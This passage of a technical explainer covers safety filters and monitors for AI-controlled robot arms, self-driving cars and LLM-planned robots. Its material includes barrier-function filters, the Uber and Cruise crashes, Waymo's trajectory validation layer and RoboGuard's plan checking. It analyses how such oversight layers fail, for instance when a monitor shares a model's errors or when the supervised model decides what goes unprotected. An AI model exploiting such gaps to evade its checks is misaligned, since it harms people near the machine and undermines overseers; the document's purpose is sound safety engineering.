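$$u \le \alpha\,(d_m - v\tau) - w$$

Suppose an arm can move at 1 m/s and a person's hand can approach it at 0.5 m/s, so $v$ is 1.5 m/s. The camera measures a gap of 30 centimetres, and the reading is 0.1 seconds old. With $\alpha = 5$, the arm may advance at 0.25 m/s, whereas the rule without margins would permit its full speed. If the reading is 0.2 seconds old, the limit becomes −0.5 m/s, so the arm has to back away. Running the filter at 200 Hz helps little if the program that locates the hand runs once a second, because the filter would use each reading 200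 times.

### How AEGIS finds the obstacle

AEGIS has to turn a camera image and an instruction into a function $h$. It does so in five steps:

1. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and an image and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. GroundingDINO, a detector that searches images for objects described in words, draws a box around it.
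3. Depth cameras convert the box into a cloud of points in space. The program discards the farthest 20% of the points as likely errors and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, covers the gripper.
5. Twenty times a second, the quadratic program corrects the VLA's command so that the two ellipsoids stay apart.

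Only the fifth step runs throughout the task. It takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of each control cycle, because the slow models have already reduced the scene to one ellipsoid. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose the object and the gripper.

The proof also depends on the low-level controller beneath the filter. On Hu and colleagues' physical arm, the VLA runs at 15 Hz and this controller at 1,000 Hz. The filter corrects the motion that the VLA requests, and the controller then computes how to move the joints to produce it. An error in the controller would go straight to the motors. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, note that with their similar filter, safety extends to the whole arm only as far as the low-level controller follows the corrected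 command.

### What it prevented

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a benchmark they call SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of exercises for robot arms. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target object and another with it in the arm's path. With 50 random layouts per version, the benchmark has 1,600 episodes.

The VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes on its own and in 68.9% with the filter. The filter also raised task completion from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm tended to knock obstacles over in ways that hid the target. Completion fell only on the suite of long tasks, from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a physical arm, but they present those results as a video instead of measured rates.

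An independent rerun supports the simulated figures. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) ran the public AEGIS code with a different vision-language model and measured collisions in 30.8% of episodes, close to the 31.1% implied by Hu and colleagues' result. The benchmark counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, so many of these collisions may be light nudges.

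Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception. Sometimes the vision-language model names the wrong object, the detector gets an object's position wrong, or point-cloud clean-up removes part of the object. They add that the ellipsoid covers only the gripper, so the forearm can still sweep a glass off the table.

### Moving obstacles and the rest of the arm

Agarwal's filter extends AEGIS in both respects. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds one constraint to the quadratic program. The system still identifies the obstacle only once, at the start, because naming and detecting it take about 1.6 seconds on a laptop. After that, it tracks the obstacle by optical flow, which follows small patches of an image from frame to frame, and moves the obstacle's ellipsoid to match. Each tracking update takes about 3 milliseconds, and the filter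 takes about 2.

The table gives the results for π0.5. The columns for moving obstacles average six conditions, in one of which the obstacle stays still.

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacle | Completed without collision, still obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle | Completed without collision, moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 15.1% | 65.6% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 30.8% | 49.8% | 35.7% | 44.9% |
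| Agarwal's filter | 27.0% | 51.7% | 27.3% | 50.4% |

Compared with AEGIS, the lower collision rate with moving obstacles is statistically significant, but the higher rate of safe completion is not. On a small physical arm, Agarwal counted contact with the obstacle in 3 of 16 filtered trials and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. The arm completed 11 filtered trials and 13 unfiltered ones.

Agarwal also measured how much perception contributes to the collisions. When the obstacle moved 30 centimetres during the task, the arm hit it in 46.0% of episodes without a filter, 30.3% with a filter that used only the obstacle's starting position, and 22.4% with a filter that tracked the obstacle. The rate was still 18.4% when the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact shape and position, so better cameras would remove only a small part of the remaining collisions.

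Several features of the design could account for the rest. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, the filter only approximates how the lower controller will move the joints, and the barrier condition has no term for the obstacle's speed, the $w$ in the rule above. Also, when the quadratic program finds no allowed command, the system executes the VLA's original one, which removes the protection when the arm has the least room to move. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop instead, which is usually the better fallback for an arm bolted to a table.

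The obstacles in these tests moved at 5 cm/s. Updating their positions once a second instead of twenty times a second made little difference to the collision rate, but with an update every four seconds, the rate was about the same as with no tracking. A person's hand can move twenty times as fast, and at that speed, with one update a second, the tracked position would be off by up to a metre.

### Using the model's own attention

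Park and colleagues protect everything in the scene except the object the arm is supposed to touch. They identify that object by reading one of π0.5's attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which portions of the input matter at each step. They found that this head reliably concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach. Reading it takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole system, including tracking every object, takes 49.3 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control cycle.

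They tested the attention method on SafeLIBERO with an added level in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. Averaged over the four suites, the arm collided in 27% of episodes with this method, compared with 71% for a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start and 76% for no filter. With still obstacles, the fixed-position filter often did better. On long tasks with an obstacle in the path, its collision rate was 14.0%, compared with 39.5% for the attention method. But the fixed-position filter had an advantage because the simulator gave it the obstacle's true outline.

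One weakness of this method as oversight is that the supervised model determines which object goes unprotected. If π0.5 mistakes a wine glass for the cup it should pick up, its attention will probably be on the glass, and the filter will let the gripper close on it. If the model is uncertain and no object clearly stands out, the filter treats the whole scene as obstacles, but this doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong.

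*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a way to avoid estimating obstacle positions. A network learns to imitate a filter given exact information about the scene, then works from ordinary camera images. In real trials it increased the clearance to people and objects, but the robots were moving through a space, not handling objects with arms. Transfer to unseen environments is left for future work. A learned filter also makes errors, which are harder to bound than an error in a measured distance.

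### When a correction leads somewhere unfamiliar

The quadratic program keeps each correction small, but it doesn't check whether the VLA can continue from the arm's new position. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the gripper to heights that were rare in the VLA's training data, after which the VLA sometimes behaved erratically and never recovered. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with filtering. Some of those episodes would otherwise have ended in a collision, so the increase is not purely a drawback of filtering.

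*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an AEGIS-style filter on a physical arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle always in the direct path, and each setting had 20 trials. Without the filter, π0.5 hit the obstacle every time, though it completed 30% of the sponge trials and 45% of the drawer trials. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle but completed only 5% of the trials for each task. GR00T N1.5, another VLA, completed 40% of the trials for each task with the same filter, so how much the filter reduces task completion depends heavily on the model.

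Their remedy, InteR-VLA, changes the training data but not the filter. Human operators demonstrated each task along varied routes, curving or passing to one side, so that the VLA's training data included the kinds of positions a filter might push the arm into. With the same number of demonstrations, π0.5's completion rate under the filter rose from 5% to 65% for the sponge and 75% for the drawer. Demonstrations of steering around actual obstacles raised it to 75% for the sponge and 90% for the drawer.

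None of the 240 filtered trials with familiar obstacles ended in a collision. That is a far better record than in SafeLIBERO, but it covers only two tasks. The new training data alone did not prevent collisions. With the filter off, the two retrained versions of π0.5 avoided collisions in only 80% and 65% of sponge trials, and in 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence of how much training alone can reduce collisions. The benchmark has 75 simulated tasks, some with moving obstacles or objects in a human hand, and includes 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. A version of π0.5 trained on demonstrations without obstacles collided in 60.3% of trials. After training on 500 of the safe demonstrations per task, π0.5 collided in 10.0% of trials with unfamiliar hand-held objects. The two figures may not cover the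 same tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safe demonstrations help a great deal. A 10% collision rate would still be unacceptable near people.

### Correcting a whole chunk

Filtering can also spoil the smoothness of a movement. The actions in a chunk belong together, and a filter that corrects them one at a time may push the arm back and forth. Cui and colleagues therefore propose a filter that corrects the whole chunk in one calculation. It looks for a sequence of actions that stays close to the original, changes smoothly from one action to the next and satisfies

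$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k - \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \ge 0$$

at every step $k$. The number $\gamma$ plays the same role as $\alpha T$ in the wall example. The term $\xi_k$ is slack, an amount by which the sequence may break the rule in return for a penalty.

The slack ensures that the calculation always has an answer, even when no safe sequence exists, but it also makes the barrier a strong preference that the program can override if obeying it would sacrifice too much smoothness or depart too far from the original chunk. The filter runs the calculation at the start of the chunk, so it cannot respond to an object that moves halfway through. Agarwal's filter avoids that delay by checking each action against the arm's measured position immediately before execution.

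So far, the evidence for chunk-level filtering is a single physical demonstration. A robot arm moving a bowl onto a plate knocked over a bottle without the filter and went around it with the filter. Cui and colleagues give no collision rates for the method, so it is not yet known whether the smoother motion makes the arm less safe.

### Rejecting a chunk instead of changing it

A gate can reject bad actions instead of correcting them. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score each chunk of five actions before the arm executes it. If the score is too low, the VLA produces another chunk, up to a limit of five. If all of them fail, the arm executes the one with the highest predicted value. The gate is inactive for the first 20 steps of each task.

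Pre-VLA's training labels came from a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring, with penalties for chunks that preceded a failure such as a collision or a dropped object. Pre-VLA can therefore reject a poor grasp, which measuring the distance to obstacles would miss. But a low score can mean either that an action is dangerous or that it is ineffective, and Pre-VLA offers no guarantee comparable to the barrier condition.

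In tests against the critic's labels, Pre-VLA let through 2.0% of the bad chunks and rejected 4.9% of the good ones. Across four simulated LIBERO suites, it raised the average success rate of a weak VLA from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several chunks did not consistently help, so the improvement came from the scoring. Sun and colleagues do not report how many collisions the gate prevented.

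Each check takes 184 milliseconds, about 500 times as long as AEGIS's correction. Together, the checks and extra attempts raised the average decision time from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds. A chunk of five actions lasts a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual rate of 20 per second. A physical arm would therefore spend most of its time waiting, even if it computed the next chunk while the current one ran.

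Pre-VLA's gate has one advantage over a barrier filter. It only approves chunks that the VLA produced, so it doesn't force the arm into movements the VLA has never learned. For the same reason, it can't create a detour if all five attempts run into the bottle. A system could use both, with the gate choosing a chunk and a barrier filter correcting the individual actions in that chunk.

### Hazards that have no shape

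A filter that measures only the distance between objects would let a robot arm hold a cup of water 20 centimetres above a laptop, even though the water could spill. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address this by having a language model write extra constraints for a fast filter to enforce. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, places AEGIS in a fast loop and RoboGuard, which applies rules to whole plans, in a slow loop that runs about once a second. Brunke and colleagues' design connects the two kinds of loop.

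The system first builds a three-dimensional map that labels each object. The language model then receives a description of the scene, the object in the gripper and each object nearby, and returns three kinds of restriction. For a cup of water and a laptop, the restrictions are that the cup must not go above the laptop, the arm should be cautious near the laptop, and the gripper must not rotate freely. If the gripper holds a dry sponge instead, the arm may pass over the laptop.

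Each answer becomes part of the barrier calculation. To express "above", the program extends the laptop's points upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around the column they form. The function $h$ is positive outside the column and negative inside it, so the same condition that keeps a gripper away from a bottle keeps the cup out of the empty space above the laptop. "Caution" lowers the permitted rate of approach, as a smaller $\alpha$ would, so the arm slows down earlier. The system recognises 12 spatial relationships, including "under" and "around". Brunke and colleagues demonstrated it with a human operator steering the arm and with learned policies in a real kitchen.

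The language model can be slow because the filter enforces the model's constraints at every step without querying it again. But if someone puts down a laptop mid-task, no constraint covers it until the system has mapped it and the language model has processed it. The filter also depends on the quality of the language model's output. It can keep the cup out of the column, but it cannot detect that the model left out the laptop.

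Cui and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how often a model might miss such a hazard. They gave dangerous instructions to two models designed for robots and counted refusals. RoboBrain2.0-7B refused 80% of the openly harmful instructions, 40% of those that hid a physical hazard and 20% of those in which the danger depended on context, as it does with the cup and the laptop. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36% respectively. Both models are small, and refusing an instruction is a different task from listing constraints, so a stronger model might do much better.

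Even with a complete list of constraints, a barrier filter would only prevent harmful movements. Cui and colleagues saw VLAs pick up the wrong object when several objects in the scene looked alike, moving smoothly and touching nothing else. The filter would pass those commands unchanged unless a constraint protected the object.

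## Driverless cars: checking each trajectory, and two crashes where protection failed

A robot arm bolted to a table can usually stop where it is when a filter finds no safe command. But a car at 40 mph travels 18 metres every second, and its software has to predict where everyone nearby will be when the car arrives. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in the United States, therefore checks each trajectory (a planned path with a speed at every point) before the car follows it. Two earlier crashes, one with an Uber car and one with a Cruise car, help explain what such a check must get right. Both cars had protective functions, but Uber's held back the brakes and Cruise's moved the car when it should have stayed still.

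### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was at the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records.

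| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary, not in the path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
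| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary, not in the path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | suppression ends; alarm sounds, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | bicycle | operator takes the wheel |

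The sensors registered the woman when the car was about 107 metres away, so the main failure was in prediction. Each time her classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people who did.

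### The suppressed second

Uber's software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could confirm the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

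If the danger remained when the one-second suppression ended, the software braked to avoid the collision only if it could do so within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. The operator received no alert when the suppression began, and in Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The designers of Auto GCAS had also worried about false alarms, so they delayed the jet's automatic pull-up until the last moment at which it would still work. Uber's delay began after the equivalent moment, because its software defined an emergency as a situation in which the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision.

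The delay was only part of the problem. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency, and it travelled nearly 19 of those metres during the second in which braking was suppressed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring brake lag, shows what braking immediately would have done under different braking limits.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
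|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (with the build-up limit Uber adopted later) | about 23 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (about the most the tyres could deliver) | stops about 1.5 metres short |

Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph, because the brakes would still have been building up force when the car reached her. The limit on how quickly braking could increase, which Uber had set to prevent abrupt manoeuvres, accounted for most of the remaining difference.

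### The braking system Uber had switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking used a separate camera and radar. Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control. Both companies said that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system active, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It avoided her partly because slowing down gave her time to move out of the way. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the NTSB also cites a closed-course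 test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre. In that test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

The factory system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. Its main advantage was that it would have braked hard immediately, however Uber's software had identified the object ahead.

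### The operator

Uber's last safeguard was the operator, who was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. Her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and she braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking from there could have stopped it in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. The alarm came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

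The Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and treated it as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. During the trip, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. A better driving system makes complacency worse, because its supervisor sees fewer failures.

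Uber had also weakened its supervision of the operators. In autumn 2017 it went from two people per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though checks over eleven months had found 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It removed the one-second delay on braking, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, kept each object's history when its label changed and left Volvo's braking system switched on. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for deciding which system's braking command took priority. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.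 Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but a car needs to brake hard less often at 25 mph than at 45.

### Cruise's car in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, was driving next to a Nissan. The Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by its lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, combined the timelines from the two documents. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

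| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault in the wheels and begins to stop the car |
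| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, after dragging her about 6 metres |

The software selected the car's response to a collision partly based on where the car was hit. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put. After a less severe side collision, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. Just before impact, the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car and selected pulling over.

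The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the car's position as a valid place to stop. The car moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. Its left-hand camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

In the end, a check on the car's own condition stopped the car. The woman's body made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Without this check, the car could have continued for up to 30 metres while looking for a place to stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the stop was gradual, although Exponent calls it immediate. It took three seconds, while braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped a car travelling at 7.7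 mph in about half a second.

Pulling over is a common fallback for driverless cars. The goal is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Pulling over usually makes sense after a flat tyre or a failed sensor, when standing in traffic is the main danger. After a collision, someone may be under the car, which makes moving the greater danger. Koopman argues that the software should not move the car until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone under the car.

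### What remote staff could see and do

Cruise had contractors in Arizona who could connect to a car that needed help, but nobody watched each car continuously. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second video of the collision. They also connected to its cameras and microphones, apparently with a slight delay, and by then the car was dragging the woman. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them saw a "ped flung onto hood of AV" and could hear the bumps, while another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview either of them, so these details come only from the notes.

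The remote workers had almost no chance to intervene. Exponent estimates that most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead. A remote worker who connected 5 seconds after impact and reacted that quickly would have sent a stop command at 6.5 seconds, when the car had already begun to stop by itself. Faster staff or a better video link would have brought the command a second or two earlier, but the dragging had begun 1.83 seconds after impact.

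Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote help after any collision. The remote worker would then be a gate rather than a monitor. A stopped car can usually wait safely, unlike a biped in mid-stride. But waiting can block traffic, and Cruise had already faced public criticism for this after several of its cars stalled in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the decision to make the cars pull over by themselves. A stopped car can also be in danger, for instance on a railway crossing, so a rule to wait would need a few exceptions.

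The rest of the company was also slow to learn what the remote staff knew. Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor. More than six hours after the crash, an engineer examining data from the remote centre told colleagues that the car had moved again, probably with the woman underneath. Later that day, safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided not to, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed its regulators that day, but in most of the briefings nobody mentioned it.

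California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere, and it later lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers the software in 950 vehicles and describes an update to collision detection that, according to the company, would have kept the car where it was. The update corrects the error behind this crash, but the software would still determine the car's response after an impact, and another unusual collision could cause it to respond wrongly.

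### Waymo's fast and slow parts

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes a fast part and a slow part that both feed a shared decoder:

1. A sensor-fusion encoder combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. It identifies objects and passes on further information as embeddings. This is the fast part.
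2. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. This is the slow part.
3. A "World Decoder" takes in the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories for the car.
4. A validation layer verifies the trajectories.

The slow model, a vision-language model, supplies what Waymo calls semantic hints. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be clear, so the fast part has no geometric reason to avoid that lane. The slow model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, but it does not steer. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explained that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own.

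The validation layer is a gate that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. It acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. In principle, it could reject both bad plans from the slow part and bad responses from the fast part. Neither post explains what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, although the Cruise crash showed how much that can matter.

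### How independent the validation layer is

Waymo's August post describes the layer as independent, separate and "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). The December post calls it "separate and rigorous" but lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the World Decoder, which also proposes the trajectories. Both descriptions can be true if the layer is a separate program that uses some information from the decoder. The protection it adds would then depend on which information it shares.

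Suppose a validation program had checked trajectories in Uber's car using the software's own predictions. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, those predictions did not put the woman in the car's path, so the program would have approved a trajectory straight towards her, even with a strict rule against collisions and entirely separate code. Volvo's braking system could have acted differently because it had its own sensors and estimated her position itself.

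A layer can also share errors with the driving model through training. If both networks learn from the same examples, both may fail on scenes missing from those examples. Waymo builds its driving model, its simulator and its "Critic", which reviews driving for mistakes, from the same foundation model. The company says that without a strong Critic, its driver would risk "grading its own homework". Sharing a foundation model brings back some of that risk, though Waymo also learns from collisions and rider complaints, which don't depend on the model's judgement.

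Complete independence also causes problems. Two systems with separate sensors will sometimes disagree about whether an object is there, and every false veto makes the car brake or stop unnecessarily. Uber faced both this problem and radar interference, and responded by switching one system off. Its later solution suggests that engineers can manage conflicts between the two systems, at least at low speed.

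Based on well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers in the places where it operates. This is strong evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes, because a driving model that rarely proposes dangerous trajectories would have a good record even with weak validation. A better measure would be how many dangerous trajectories the layer rejected and how many collisions followed a trajectory it had approved.

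### What a trajectory check can catch

A check against physical limits can, within milliseconds, catch a path that would hit a detected car, leave the road or take a bend too fast. Catching other errors requires information that the trajectory does not contain.

Whether a path is legal often depends on what the objects and signals around the car mean. A car may be able to pass a stationary bus on a smooth, collision-free path, but if the bus is a US school bus with its red lights flashing, that path is usually illegal, and children may be about to cross. A validation layer can enforce this rule only if some part of the system has recognised the lights. If the layer relies on a model to detect them and the model misses them, the layer will approve the path.

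People hidden from view are a separate problem. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead, and the car starts to brake at 7 m/s² after a quarter of a second. It needs nearly 12 metres to stop from 25 mph, but only about 5 from 15 mph. A check that covers only detected objects would approve either speed, because the road is clear until the child appears. To reject the higher speed, it would have to allow for someone being behind the van. Doing that for every parked vehicle would make the car very slow, so designers have to decide where to do it, perhaps near schools and bus stops.

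The Cruise car had a similar weakness. Its software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own trajectory and found none. The car held its speed for a second after the Nissan hit her, then accelerated slightly. Koopman argues that a collision in the next lane should count as a warning, because nobody can predict where the people and vehicles will end up. Exponent says the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but calculates that braking when she landed in the car's lane would have avoided contact.

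Pulling over was even harder for a trajectory check to catch, because the manoeuvre was slow and stayed near the kerb, and the software was tracking no object in the way. To block it, the check would have needed either a record that someone might be under the car or a rule against moving after an unexplained impact.

### The case for end-to-end driving

Some companies are moving away from designs with separate parts. The August 2026 Axios article *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which take in raw sensor data and output steering commands directly. The companies say these systems are capable of humanlike reasoning.

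The Tempe crash supports part of their case. Uber's engineers had written a rule that discarded an object's history when its label changed, and had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A network trained on enough real driving might have used the woman's steady movement across the road, however it labelled her. Waymo accepts some of this argument. It has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, and it says data, rather than "brittle human priors", should determine what is relevant. It also trains its foundation model end to end.

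Waymo objects to running such a network without a check on its output. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", and that a car on the road cannot reload and try again. He said purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Waymo therefore keeps readable outputs, such as lists of objects and road layouts, that a validation program can test. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove its rivals right.

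A separate system can still oversee a car driven by a single end-to-end network. Emergency braking like Volvo's needs no information from the driving software, so a company could add it to such a car. But it would react only to imminent collisions, so it wouldn't stop the car from running a red light on an empty road. If the network also produced a trajectory for the next few seconds, a separate program could check that too. Without a trajectory, the program would have to estimate where the car was going next from the current steering command alone.

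## RoboGuard: checking a language model's plan before a robot executes it

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before a robot carries it out. A protected language model first turns general safety rules into specific constraints for the robot's current surroundings. A program then compares the plan with those constraints and changes the plan wherever it violates them. A check on the robot's trajectory would probably allow it to park in front of an emergency exit, because the robot touches nobody and follows a smooth path. The danger is easier to spot in the plan, which names where the robot will stop.

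### From general rules to specific constraints

Engineers give RoboGuard its safety rules and a description of the robot before the robot starts work. A rule such as "do not block emergency exits" is general, so RoboGuard gets the specifics from the robot's semantic graph, a map that labels places and objects and records how they connect. If the map contains a fire door with a landing in front of it, the protected model has to work out that a robot standing on the landing would block the door, and then write a constraint that the robot must never stop there. The model reasons in writing before it produces the constraint, and Ravichandran and colleagues found that this made RoboGuard work better.

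RoboGuard shields the model that writes its constraints, called the "root of trust", from malicious prompts, so wording that misleads the planner doesn't reach it. But RoboGuard relies on the robot's own map, so its constraints will leave out any person missing from that map. A trajectory check may similarly rely on the driving software's own predictions.

### A rule in temporal logic

RoboGuard can express its constraints in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some later step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". Take the rule "never enter the storeroom while a person is inside". Let $p$ be true when a person is in the storeroom, and let $e$ be true at any step in which the robot enters it. The rule becomes

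$$\mathbf{G}\,(p \rightarrow \neg e)$$

or "at every step, if a person is inside, the robot does not enter". Suppose the map shows a person in the storeroom and the planner proposes three steps.

| Step | Person inside ($p$) | Robot enters ($e$) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive along the corridor | true | false | satisfied |
| 2. Go into the storeroom | true | true | broken |
| 3. Photograph the shelves | true | false | satisfied |

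The plan fails because the rule must hold at every step. A program can find the failure by converting the formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads the plan. This one needs two states, "satisfied so far" and "broken". It moves to "broken" at the first step where $p$ and $e$ are both true, and stays there. Reading a plan takes almost no time. Building the automaton can take longer, because in the worst case the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but a rule about one room is short, so its automaton is small.

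In the third step, the robot is in the storeroom with the person and the formula is still satisfied, because it forbids only entering. It would also permit the robot to stay if someone walked in later. A stricter rule, that the robot and a person must never be in the room together, is one that the robot can't guarantee, since it doesn't control the person. A workable compromise is that the robot must leave at the next step:

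$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((p \wedge r) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg r\big)$$

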